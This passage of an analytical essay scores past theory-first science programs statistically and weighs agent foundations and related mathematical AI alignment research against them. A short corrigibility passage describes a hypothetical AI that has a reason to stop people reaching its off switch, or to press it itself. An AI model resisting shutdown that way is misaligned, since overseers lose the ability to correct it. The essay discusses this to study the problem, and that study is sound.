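| Thermodynamics, 1824 | Disputed: engineers could measure an engine's work but not the limit | Yes: one argument covered steam, air and alcohol | Yes: engineers were arguing about the best substance | Yes: can anything beat steam? | No: Carnot worked alone |
| Computability, 1936 | No: a yes-or-no property, not a number | Yes: others could rework Turing's proof | No: no general-purpose computers | Yes: Hilbert's question | Disputed: ordinary posts |
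| Information theory, 1950 | Yes: bits per second | Yes: Shannon's codes | Yes: engineers had to compare lines | Yes: reach a given rate with few errors | Yes: AT&T, since the 1920s |
| Modern cryptography, 1984 | Disputed: the attacker's advantage has a definition, but nobody can calculate it | Yes: a scheme with a proof to copy | Yes: people kept breaking ciphers | Yes: the guessing game | Disputed: ordinary posts |
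| Differential privacy, 2006 | Yes: ε | Yes: noise added to a count | Yes: census offices already disguised records | Yes: the best accuracy for a given ε | Disputed: ordinary posts |
| Chaos theory, 1976 | No: Feigenbaum had not published his constant | Disputed: easy to run on a calculator, but not yet known to apply elsewhere | Disputed: it could explain forecasters' failures but not prevent them | Disputed: exact for formulas, not for fluids | Disputed: ordinary posts |
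| **Failures** | | | | | |
| Cybernetics, 1950 | No: no measure of regulation | Disputed: Wiener's methods worked for signals, not for cells | Disputed: control engineers had a use for it, but few others did | No: "explain self-regulation" | Yes: it attracted grants |
| Catastrophe theory, 1976 | No: nothing to measure in a dog | Yes: the cardboard machine | No: prison staff had not asked for it | Disputed: exact for the seven forms, not for dogs | Disputed: ordinary posts |
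| Memetics, 1997 | No: no agreed unit | No: no solved problem to copy | No: nobody was waiting for a count of memes | No: no agreed test of an answer | Disputed: ordinary posts |
| Hull's learning theory, 1940 | Disputed: psychologists could count errors but not interference | Yes: anyone could repeat the list experiments | No: few outsiders cared about nonsense syllables | Yes: some fifty theorems to check | Yes: a Yale institute backed the team |
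| Molecular nanotechnology, 1986 | No: nothing to measure yet | No: no working assembler | No: chemists had other methods | No: no agreed test of a design | No: philanthropists were only starting |
| Mathematical biophysics, 1938 | Disputed: the predicted cell size depended on convenient assumptions | Disputed: colleagues reused the models, biologists did not | No: biologists had not asked for it | Disputed: exact for round drops, not for cells | Yes: Rockefeller money |

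The twelve programs are illustrations, not a random sample, and they leave out forgotten failures. The table includes equal numbers of successes and failures by choice, so it can't show how often theory-first programs succeed. Likelihood ratios don't require that rate, because they compare the share of successes that had a feature with the share of failures that did. But the ratios do depend on which failures the sample includes. Hindsight may also have affected the scores.

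### From counts to odds

If every disputed entry counts as a no, five of the six successes and two of the six failures had exemplars. The likelihood ratio is

(5/6) / (2/6) = 2.5

A funder also needs a prior, meaning an estimate of a program's chance of success made before looking at the feature. Suppose the funder thinks that one program in ten succeeds, or odds of 1 to 9. Finding an exemplar multiplies those odds by 2.5, which raises the probability from 10 percent to about 22 percent (2.5/11.5). Lacking an exemplar is stronger evidence. One of the six successes and four of the six failures lacked one, so its absence multiplies the original odds by 0.25 and lowers the probability from 10 percent to about 3 percent.

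Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce such a split. Seven of the twelve programs had exemplars. Of the 792 ways to choose seven programs from twelve, 96 include at least five successes, so a feature unrelated to success would do at least this well with a probability of about 0.12 (the one-sided *p*). The usual 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from 0.8 to 8.2, so the funder's 10 percent could become anything from 8 to 48 percent.

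Four successes clearly had an engineering practice and no failure did, so the ratio is infinite. A funder who took that literally would be certain that any program with such a practice would succeed. *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* describes a common remedy, the Haldane correction, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. The ratio becomes (4.5/7) / (0.5/7), or 9, with an interval from 0.6 to 138.

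| Feature | Successes with a clear yes | Failures with a clear yes | Likelihood ratio | One-sided *p* | Ratio if every disputed entry is a yes | Lowest and highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 4 | 0 | 9 (corrected) | 0.03 | 5 | 4 to 11 |
| Exact problems | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.04 | 2 | 1.7 to 6 |
| Central quantity | 2 | 0 | 5 (corrected) | 0.23 | 2 | 1 to 9 |
| Exemplars | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.12 | 1.5 | 1.3 to 3 |
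| Patronage | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.2 to 1.7 |

Two of the five features pass the usual 5 percent test, but none passes the 1 percent threshold set by a common adjustment for testing several features, which divides 5 percent by the number tested. The evidence would also count as weak in forensic science. *Honey authenticity* (Walker, Cowen and colleagues, 2022), a paper on detecting adulterated honey, reproduces a scale on which a ratio between 1 and 10 counts as weak or limited support.

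### Features that occur together

If the features are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so a program that has several looks much stronger. Three features with a ratio of 2.5 each would give a combined ratio of 15.6, which would raise the funder's 10 percent to about 63 percent. Independence here means that among successes, programs with one feature are no more or less likely to have the others, and that the same holds among failures. If the three features always occur together, the second and third add no information, and the probability rises only to 22 percent, as it would with one feature.

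Doctors face the same problem when they combine tests. *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* examines five tests for a bacterial infection. A model that assumed the tests were independent predicted that 49 patients would test positive on all five, but 69 did.

The overlap among the twelve programs is much worse. Every program with clearly exact problems also had an exemplar, and every program with a clear practice had both. Multiplying the ratios for exact problems and exemplars gives 12.5, which would raise a probability of 10 percent to 58 percent. But five successes and one failure had both features, a ratio of 5, which raises the probability only to 36 percent, the same as exact problems alone. Multiplying all three ratios, including the one for practice, would make a funder 93 percent confident. The programs with all three features are simply the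 four that had a practice, so the right figure from this table is 50 percent.

The overlap probably arises because a solved problem is hard to rework if nobody can say exactly what the problem was, and engineers who experience a difficulty can often say what would remove it. When two findings may be strongly correlated, Walker and colleagues suggest counting only one, and consider it justifiable to choose the one with the larger ratio. A funder who followed this advice would count the engineering practice and give almost no extra credit for the rest.

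### Changing the disputed scores

Eighteen of the sixty entries are disputed. Rohlfing (2015) argues in *Why simulations are appropriate for evaluating Qualitative Comparative Analysis* that when researchers can't defend one choice over another, the natural solution is to run the analysis both ways. Changing all eighteen from no to yes makes the features look less different but doesn't change their order.

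Changing a single entry can have a larger effect. If control engineers count as a practice that needed cybernetics, the ratio for practice falls from 9 to 4, below exact problems and central quantities. If the errors that Hull's colleagues counted qualify as a central quantity, the ratio for central quantities falls from 5 to 2, below exemplars. Scoring catastrophe theory's problems as exact lowers the ratio for exact problems to 2.5, level with exemplars. There are so few failures that one more failed program with a feature changes that feature's ratio a lot.

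The last column of the table of ratios gives the results of settling every dispute for or against a feature. Practice never falls below 4 and exemplars never rise above 3, so practice ranks above exemplars however the disputes are settled. It also always ranks above patronage. Its first place is less certain, because exact problems can reach 6 and central quantities 9.

All six disputes about patronage depend on whether an ordinary university post counts. If it does, five programs in each group had patronage and the ratio is 1. If only dedicated support counts, the ratio is 0.33, because cybernetics, Hull and Rashevsky had it and most of the successes did not. The ratio would rise above 1, making patronage a good sign, only if professorships counted for the successes but not for the failures.

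The outcomes are open to dispute as well. If every program were judged after twenty years, thermodynamics would count as a failure, since hardly anyone had used Carnot's book by 1844. The ratio for central quantities would then be 6.7, ahead of practice at 4.2, exact problems at 2.8 and exemplars at 1.9. With the original outcomes, the ratio for central quantities is 5, but it falls to 3.5 if we leave out information theory, which suggested the idea of a central quantity.

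### Combinations of features

The analysis so far treats the features one at a time or multiplies their scores, which could miss other patterns. Exact problems may help only when engineers want the answers, or there may be two quite different ways to succeed. The sociologist Charles Ragin introduced qualitative comparative analysis in 1987 to look for such patterns. Mello (2023), in *Qualitative comparative analysis*, illustrates the method with 51 leaders of democracies that sent troops to Iraq. He found four combinations of conditions that went with an early withdrawal, including a new left-wing leader with no election coming up.

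The method begins with a truth table, which lists every possible combination of features and shows how the cases with each combination turned out. If two combinations both go with success and differ in only one feature, the researcher drops that feature because it makes no difference in that context. Thermodynamics and computability both succeeded, and if disputed entries count as no, they differ only in whether there was a practice. So a practice made no difference for programs that had exemplars and exact problems but no central quantity or patron, a context-specific finding that a likelihood ratio can't express.

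Rubinson and Ragin (2025), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research*, say that the method suits studies of 10 to 50 cases, so twelve is not in itself too few. They also warn that the method describes patterns and does not establish causes, and that it is the wrong technique for measuring one feature's separate effect.

Using five features is a problem because they can combine in 32 ways, and the twelve programs cover only eight. Glaesser (2022), in *Limited diversity and QCA solution types*, notes that such clustering is common in social research. Chaos theory, memetics and molecular nanotechnology share the combination in which no feature is clearly present, although only chaos theory succeeded. Rubinson and Ragin call this a contradiction and advise going back to the cases to find out what the scoring missed. The contradiction here probably comes from the scoring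 date, because chaos theory would have scored much better a few years after 1976.

If one sets that combination aside and lets the method assume whatever it likes about the 24 empty ones, it returns two equally simple accounts of success:

- a program has an engineering practice, or it has exact problems and no patron
- a program has a central quantity, or it has exact problems and no patron

The twelve programs fit both accounts equally well, so they can't show whether practice or measurement matters. The part about patrons is absurd because, taken at face value, it means that Hull would have succeeded if Yale had stopped funding him. It comes from comparing computability with Hull's theory, and the only difference between them in the table is that Hull had dedicated support.

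There are 924 ways to label six of the twelve programs as successes, and each of them produces at least one combination that always goes with success. Five of the programs each have a combination that no other program shares, so if any of those five is labelled a success, its combination always goes with success. If all five are labelled failures, the six successes are among the other seven programs, which share three combinations. The one failure among those seven can fall in only one combination, so the other two contain only successes.

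This happens with larger samples too. Gibson and Vann (2016), in *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, looked for combinations of five conditions that went with Tea Party rallies in Florida's 67 counties. When they ran the method on random data sets with the same number of counties and the same proportions, it still returned a result for about 94 percent of them. Requiring at least three counties per combination and 90 percent agreement among them lowered the figure to about 6 percent. Among the twelve programs, only one combination is shared by at least three, which are chaos theory, memetics and molecular nanotechnology. Only one of those three succeeded, so under the stricter rule the method would return nothing.

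Mello's rule of thumb is at least four cases per condition, so five features would need at least twenty programs. However, Arel-Bundock (2022) used simulations in *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis* to show that the method often needs large data sets and can be highly sensitive to misclassified cases, and that mistakes are harder to avoid as data sets grow. Somebody who scored a hundred theory-first programs would know most of them much less well than historians know cybernetics, and even for cybernetics two of the five entries are disputed.

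## What agent foundations has and lacks

Nobody knows yet how agent foundations will turn out, so hindsight can't distort its scores as it may have distorted those of the twelve past programs. A scorer's hopes can still distort them, which is a reason to score agent foundations by the same rules as the other programs.

### True Names and rival measures

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth wants definitions that keep their meaning under heavy optimisation pressure, which he calls True Names. A number that people can calculate isn't enough because, under Goodhart's law, a measure that works as a rough guide stops working once someone tries hard to maximise it. In a well-known story, planners rewarded a Soviet nail factory for the number of nails it made, and it produced huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded it for weight instead, it produced lumps of steel. A powerful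 AI system would try much harder than a factory manager to maximise whatever measure it was given.

His example is a secure electronic device that leaks a faint radio signal. The designer ensures that the leak has zero correlation with the signals inside the device, but an eavesdropper still recovers information by using more complicated statistics. For instance, suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the strength of the leak is the square of that number. The correlation is zero because a strong leak accompanies −1 as often as 1, but an eavesdropper who detects no leak knows that the signal was 0.

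Mutual information, which Shannon used to calculate how much information gets through a noisy line, detects the leak. The internal signal has an entropy of 1.58 bits, and the leak reveals 0.92 of them. If the mutual information were zero, nobody could learn anything from the leak. Zero mutual information is therefore the True Name of "leaks nothing", and zero correlation was only a proxy. The guarantee covers only the radio signal, so an eavesdropper could still try measuring the device's power consumption. Attackers broke Bluetooth by exploiting a similar gap between a proof and a real device.

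Wentworth wants True Names for optimization, goals, world models and abstraction, among other things. Optimization shows how hard they are to find. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair describes it as steering a system's state into a smaller region of the possible states, but lists how to define and measure it as open questions. A ball rolling down a hill also ends up in a small region wherever it starts, so a careless definition would count the hill as an optimizer. To test definitions, Altair keeps a list of such examples, including a bottle cap that stops water from spilling.

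Several measures of goal-directedness exist. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes one based on how well an observer can predict behaviour by assuming that it serves a particular goal. For example, a mouse might choose between turning left and right, with cheese on a randomly chosen side. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, assuming that it wants cheese improves an observer's predictions by one bit per choice over guessing. The improvement is 0.53 bits if the mouse goes to the cheese 90 percent of the time, and zero if it does so half the time. Two outsiders would get the same number if they assumed the same goal, but an observer who assumed that the mouse liked turning left would give a mouse that always finds the cheese a score of zero.

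*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) instead uses three conditions for agency. The present state must not fully determine the system's actions, the actions must affect what happens next, and predicting the future from the past must be harder or easier than predicting the past from the future. A mouse that always goes to cheese it can see would fail the first condition, because its surroundings determine what it does. It would therefore not count as an agent, even though it is the most goal-directed mouse on the other measure.

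Other researchers disagree about what to look at. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour can mislead and that a test must examine the mechanisms behind it. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) starts from living things' efforts to survive. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), even the term "world model" is ambiguous, since people use it for anything from a video generator to a learned simulator.

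Two papers reject the search for an objective measure of goal-directedness or agency. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that a goal-directedness score only measures how well a formal model fits the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether something is an agent depends on choices the observer makes, such as where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings. Someone who counts a chatbot's search tool as part of the chatbot may get a different answer from someone who doesn't.

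These papers don't prove that a True Name is impossible. In 1776, someone could have argued that temperature was subjective because thermometers disagreed, but Regnault later found a type of thermometer whose readings agreed closely with one another. Nobody has found the equivalent for agency. The field has no central quantity under the rule about two outsiders.

### Logical induction

The best-known result in agent foundations comes from *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. It is about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet had time to prove or disprove. Standard probability theory has no good way to do this, because it assumes a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Under that assumption, someone who knew the definition of pi would have to be certain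 about its trillionth digit.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains logical induction as a stock market. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices at which it will buy or sell these shares. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking a limited amount of money. This definition covers only strategies that a computer can run in polynomial time, which roughly means that the computing time doesn't grow too quickly as the problem gets larger.

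Suppose the market lists a new statement every day, each claiming that some very distant digit of pi is a 7. About one in ten will be true, and suppose no quick calculation can tell which. If the reasoner kept pricing them at 5 cents, a trader could buy one share of each and make an average profit of 5 cents a day forever. If it kept pricing them at 15 cents, a trader could profit by selling. A logical inductor's prices must therefore settle near 10 cents, a sensible probability for a digit nobody has calculated.

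The same rule implies that a logical inductor learns to recognise patterns in the truth of statements, often long before it could check the statements themselves. It also develops accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference. MIRI's researchers proved that the rule can be satisfied by giving an algorithm that satisfies it, but the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

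Other researchers can rework and extend logical induction, as an exemplar requires. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) extends it to questions that no single event will settle, and calls the original "the crown jewel of the logical uncertainty literature". But this use is still theoretical, and MIRI wanted logical induction to help people build AI systems they could rely on.

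### Why a capable agent must have a world model

A more recent theorem came from Google DeepMind, a company that builds AI. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an AI system can't become good at many long tasks without learning how its surroundings work, at least in a simplified setting with a finite number of states that the system can fully observe.

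In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose that pressing a lever opens a door with probability 0.7, but the experimenter doesn't know this figure. The experimenter asks the agent to turn left or right and then press the lever 100 times. The agent achieves its goal if it turns left and the door opens at most 50 times, or if it turns right and the door opens more than 50 times. A capable agent turns right, because more than 50 openings is far likelier.

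The experimenter then repeats the question with other numbers in place of 50. The best choice remains a right turn up to 69 and becomes a left turn at 70. The experimenter can infer from this switch that the probability is about 0.7. Doing this for every action and every state recovers the whole model from the agent's choices alone.

An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point, but not by much. If a goal contains *n* steps in sequence and the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, the error in a probability *p* is at most

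√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The lever goal has 201 steps: the opening turn, then 100 presses and 100 results. If an agent does at least 90 percent as well as the best one, the estimate is off by at most about 0.05. Longer goals make the estimate more accurate. But the theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step, and Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can act perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities.

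A simpler version of the method was also tested on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. It recovered the environment with a low average error, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem answers a question close to one on Altair's list: how to prove that an optimizer must model the world to succeed in many different worlds. It also improves on a 1970 theorem by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, which people often take to mean that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that Conant and Ashby's "model" could be a rule that takes the same action in every state, and cite Wentworth's discussion of the problem.

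Agent foundations researchers have since built on the DeepMind theorem. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), Cifuentes, who works at Dovetail, extended it to agents that choose partly at random and can't observe everything. Cifuentes proved that an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by randomizing its choices if it does more than half as well as the best possible agent. The proof also requires the agent to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem did.

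### Concepts that translate

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one mind can be sure that its concepts will translate into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob both study a container of gas and make the same predictions about two distant parts of it. Each uses a hidden quantity to explain what the two parts have in common, but their quantities may differ. Alice wants a guarantee that she could work out her quantity from Bob's, whatever his is.

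Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee exactly when her quantity meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for someone who knows the quantity, looking at one part of the gas reveals nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work the quantity out.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, at least approximately. Bob's quantity has to account for everything the two parts have in common, including the temperature, so the temperature must be recoverable from it. Alice's quantity has to be redundant because Bob might use a full description of one part as his quantity. Hers must then be recoverable from that part alone, and by the same reasoning from the other part alone.

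If an AI system's concepts met these conditions, people could hope to find a human concept such as "diamond" or "injury" inside the system. But the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions and divide the world into the same parts, which isn't true of a language model and its user. Many systems also have no quantity that meets both conditions. The anonymous critic who answered Altair says that Wentworth's one attempt to turn the theory quickly into a practical product failed.

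All three results are proper solved problems, which puts agent foundations ahead of memetics, but it is less clear whether people outside the field use them. Google DeepMind's researchers cited Wentworth for a criticism of an older theorem, and Cifuentes's paper takes a result from the company and develops it inside the field. Rashevsky's colleagues also reused one another's models while biologists ignored them. A careful scorer could reasonably decide that agent foundations has exemplars or that it lacks them.

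### Would engineers use it?

Dovetail admits in *How theory can help AI safety* that it is very hard to see how papers in abstract mathematics would change the code OpenAI's programmers write. It expects its results to resemble what computer scientists know about running times. Programmers prefer a method whose work grows with the square of the input size to one whose work grows with the cube, because doubling the input multiplies the work by four instead of eight. They can choose between them without calculating how many seconds either takes.

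Dovetail hopes to find a training method with a nonzero chance of producing an AI system that accepts correction. Later work could put a lower limit on that chance and turn the result into advice about training code. Dovetail also wants to know how the future is likely to go if a powerful system maximises a goal that doesn't quite match human values. Many researchers' beliefs about the danger of AI depend on the answer, but according to Dovetail, no theorem yet supports any of those beliefs.

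Engineers already train AI systems and have trouble finding out what those systems are aiming at, but it is less clear that they could act on a theory of agents. Carnot's readers could see which part of an engine was the boiler. The anonymous critic quotes Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leading figures, who expects the first artificial minds to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no separate part that holds the goal. If Soares is right, an engineer with a perfect definition of a goal might not know where in the system to apply it.

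The DeepMind theorem comes closest to avoiding this difficulty, because its method needs only an agent's choices. Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract a world model from a capable system and use it to check whether the system's plans are safe. They leave methods that work at a realistic scale to future research. Neither they nor Dovetail gives an example of a developer training or testing a system differently because of a theorem about agents. As with cybernetics in 1950, some engineers have a problem that the theory might address, so the entry for practice is also disputed.

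### Problems still waiting for a definition

An AI system is "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Dovetail treats a mathematical description of corrigibility as still to be found, and a simple attempt shows why finding one is difficult. If a system assigns a value of 10 to finishing its task and 4 to being switched off, it has a reason to stop anyone from reaching the switch. If the designer raises the value of being switched off to 15, the system has a reason to press the switch itself.

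Setting both values to 10 removes both reasons. But the system then also has no reason to keep the switch working or to report that the switch's wire has come loose. It meets the exact condition of gaining nothing by resisting, yet it still isn't what people meant by corrigible. The definition of a secure signature had the same problem, since it turned out not to cover Bob claiming Alice's signature as his own. Even before cryptographers found that gap, they could at least say exactly what they had proved.

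Embedded agency is the problem of describing an agent that is part of the world it acts on. Richens and colleagues avoid it, as most theories of decision-making do, by putting the agent outside an environment with a fixed list of states. A real AI system runs on chips inside the world, so a complete model of the world would have to include the system and its model, which would have to include the model again. The system therefore has to use a simplified model. Altair wants a mathematical setting in which the agent is one part of a larger changing system, but has not yet settled how to identify that part.

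Logicians could have recognised a procedure that answered Hilbert's question about logic before anyone had defined "procedure", whereas most of the work on corrigibility and embedded agency is finding the definitions. This is a growing disadvantage because AI can now prove exactly stated conjectures in weeks. Agent foundations does have some exact problems, such as what an agent must know about its environment to reach certain goals. Whether these are enough to classify the field as having exact problems is disputed, as it is for catastrophe theory, which was exact about its seven mathematical forms but not about the behaviour it was used to model, such as dog aggression.

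### Who has paid for it

Philanthropists have supported agent foundations for much longer than a single grant lasts, mainly through MIRI. In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave MIRI $500,000 after reviewing its technical work. The funder compared the papers it had examined to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and doubted that the research agenda would reduce the risks of AI much.

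In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who worked at Open Philanthropy, published a longer assessment of the same research. He thought it unlikely to apply to the kind of AI people would actually build, and found approaches based on machine learning more promising. Later that year Open Philanthropy nevertheless awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The grant was again partly a response to a result, since one of Open Philanthropy's reasons was a very positive review of logical induction by a respected machine-learning researcher.

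MIRI announced new lines of research in 2018, kept most of them private, and reported in 2020 that they had largely failed. By 2024 it had turned to public communication and policy because its leaders no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. That judgment reflected how fast MIRI expected AI to advance as well as how slowly the theory was moving. Its agent foundations researchers left to continue their work elsewhere.

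Agent foundations clearly has patronage, since outside funders now pay for some of the work. Cifuentes's paper acknowledges funding from ARIA, the British agency that supports Dovetail. Patronage is the only one of the five features that was, if anything, more common among the failed programs.

### The dispute over experiments

Altair finds it hard to imagine how an experiment would help his current work. To him, being asked for one feels like being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. Today's AI models don't show the behaviour he wants to understand, and building a system that did might be fatal.

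His anonymous critic replied that humans and language models are already available as test subjects, and that anyone can question the models cheaply. The critic saw no reason to trust a theory of agency about the first really powerful systems if it yields no conclusions about either. The critic also wanted to know which aspects of a person or a model a theory of agents describes well and which it doesn't, and thought that finding out would take new data.

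Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory, whose practitioners chose a subject that nobody can test experimentally. Altair called this a misconception. He said he was trying to build a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and that he constantly worried about whether his assumptions matched reality. After more than three years he didn't have one yet, and he said he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more.

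That answer is reasonable for a young program, but a researcher whose program was making no progress could give it too. Altair's earlier research agenda gives a funder more definite milestones to check. He began at the start of 2022 and expected to have material for a paper by the end of his third year and a substantial body of results, even if negative, by the end of his sixth, in December 2027.

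Cole Wyeth, a theoretical computer scientist, gave Showell an example of a prediction that someone had tested. Wyeth had predicted that language models would do reasonably well at Solomonoff induction without special training, just by picking up patterns in their prompts. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction from the 1960s. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, halves a program's weight for each extra binary digit in its length, and predicts whatever the programs together make most likely. No computer can carry this out in full.

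Wyeth then gave the outputs of 10,000 randomly chosen programs to versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model trained only on ordinary text. The models easily beat simple statistical methods and did only slightly worse than a network trained for the task. However, the larger versions were not consistently better, and Wyeth called the evidence very loose.

*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) tested a related question more strictly and found weaker results. It listed all 86 million valid programs up to a certain length for a very simple computer and used them to calculate the ideal probabilities exactly. The best language models gave the right answer up to 92 percent of the time. But in 45 of the 46 cases where a model's probabilities could be measured, they were further from the ideal than if the model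 had chosen at random between typing 0, typing 1 and stopping. Larger models gave more right answers, but their probabilities were no closer to the ideal.

This doesn't refute Wyeth, who predicted only that the models would do reasonably well. Ozelim and Zenil also point out that they never told the models what kind of computer had produced the examples, so the models may have started from different assumptions. But "language models approximate Solomonoff induction" now looks doubtful as an exact claim, and it took an experiment to show that. Meanwhile, theorists have begun to study imperfect versions of the method. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines how much of the method's guarantee still holds when a trained network only approximates it.

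Richard Ngo's change of mind favours Altair's side, though it reflects one researcher's judgment rather than a new result. Ngo once criticised people who reason about intelligence by analogy with physics. He now says he holds something very close to that view, and would include game theory as a central example of the study of intelligent agency. He didn't say in the thread what persuaded him.

In June 2026 a writer on the same forum argued that the popular compromise, that agent foundations is worthwhile but "needs more empirical grounding", makes no sense. The writer reasoned that if agency is like computation, a finished theory will consist of definitions and proofs, and experiments will add nothing to it, just as building computers added nothing to computability theory. If it isn't, there is no such theory to find, and in the writer's view people should do experiments on whatever remains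 of the subject and stop calling it agent foundations. Another post in the series, *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, says that none of the field's progress makes its goal feel closer, but acknowledges that nobody has a principled argument that the goal is impossible.

The argument is wrong about a theory still being sought, though it may be right about a finished one, because nobody yet knows which of the two cases is the real one, and experiments can help to find out. Thermodynamics now consists of orderly definitions and proofs, but Carnot's version had a flaw that physicists noticed only when James Joule and others measured the conversion of work into heat. Logicians also looked outside mathematics to check their definitions of "procedure", comparing them with what a person can calculate with pencil and paper. An agent foundations researcher could similarly check a definition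 of "goal" against language models, and a bad result would be a reason to change the definition.

### The verdict

Under the rules used to score the twelve past programs, agent foundations in 2026 clearly has patronage but has no central quantity. Its entries for exemplars, practice and exact problems are disputed. A funder who follows the earlier advice to count only the engineering practice, and who starts with a 10 percent estimate of success, would lower it to about 4 percent if only a clear yes counts, or raise it to about 36 percent if disputed entries count as yes for every program. The choice between these estimates depends on whether AI developers' trouble in finding out what their systems are aiming at is really a need for this theory. Both estimates are rough at best because they come from only twelve programs.

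Two of those programs score almost the same as agent foundations. Cybernetics in 1950 differs only in having no exact problems, and chaos theory in 1976 differs only in having less certain patronage. Chaos theory gained experimental support within about six years, when Feigenbaum published a number and physicists with no stake in his theory measured it in their own experiments. The DeepMind theorem is agent foundations' best candidate for a similar result, because it specifies what an experimenter should be able to extract from any sufficiently capable agent. Its only published test so far used a world with 20 states.

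## What other mathematical work on alignment has and lacks

Researchers in agent foundations start from the idea of an agent and hope to connect it to real AI systems later. Other mathematical programs start closer to those systems. Researchers in singular learning theory and computational mechanics study trained neural networks. The Alignment Research Center wants to predict a network's behavior without running it, and debate theorists design rules for training. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is the closest to agent foundations, but more of its central terms already have exact definitions than those of agent foundations.

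### Singular learning theory

A neural network can contain billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Many different settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. Singular learning theory studies how much room the weights have to move before the loss rises.

Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ (lambda). Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, define it using the volume of settings near the trained one whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε gets smaller, that volume shrinks roughly like

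ε^λ

Suppose a network has only two weights, *u* and *v*, and its loss is *u*² + *v*². The settings with a loss below ε fill a disc of area πε. Making ε 100 times smaller makes the disc's area 100 times smaller, so λ is 1. If the loss is (*u* + *v*)² instead, raising *u* and lowering *v* by the same amount doesn't change it. The settings with a loss below ε then form a strip, and making ε 100 times smaller makes the strip's area within a fixed region only 10 times smaller, so λ is 1/2. In general, each direction in which the loss rises as the square of the distance adds 1/2 to λ, a flatter direction in which it rises as the fourth power adds 1/4, and a direction in which it stays the same adds nothing.

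The coefficient λ could matter for safety because two networks can do equally well in training and behave differently afterwards. According to *Patterning* (2026), when several solutions have equal loss, Bayesian learning favours the one with the lowest λ. Companies train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step, so this result doesn't automatically apply to those networks.

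Mathematicians have calculated the coefficient exactly for some simple networks. For three-layer networks, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives an upper bound, partly because an earlier bound was sometimes far from the known values.

For large networks, researchers have to estimate λ. They nudge the weights at random, with one pull toward low loss and another toward the trained setting. They then average the rise in loss and multiply it by the strength of the first pull, τ. If the loss rises in just one direction, with the square of the distance moved, the average rise is 1/(2τ) when τ is large, and multiplying by τ gives the correct value, 1/2. But Ji and colleagues found that in a real language model the usual procedure moves each weight by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions. A pull strong enough to prevent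 this dominates the estimate.

Ji and colleagues tested a more careful version on Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, using copies saved at 154 points in its training. The model had to close nested brackets of four kinds, and the fully trained model chose correctly 59.5 percent of the time. They first altered or removed the outputs of components to identify which ones were responsible. Then they measured how sensitive the model's predictions were to small changes in the weights of each of its 144 components. This sensitivity is the Fisher information, an older and simpler measure than λ.

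Changes in a component's total Fisher information from one saved copy of the model to the next correlated with changes in how much the model depended on that component. The median rank correlation was 0.51, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but much of this was a trend shared by the whole model. A count of the constrained directions, which is closer to λ, was more specific to individual components. It tracked changes in importance across components in general, but not the growth of a component already in the bracket-matching circuit.

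These results raise the question of whether λ is useful for anything that Fisher information can't already do. Ji and colleagues say that earlier estimates at this scale never separated the two. They do differ, because λ counts a direction in which the loss rises like a fourth power and Fisher information ignores it, but nobody has shown that developers need this distinction to tell a safe network from a dangerous one. AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, asks whether λ could predict sudden changes in a model's honesty during training.

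### Computational mechanics

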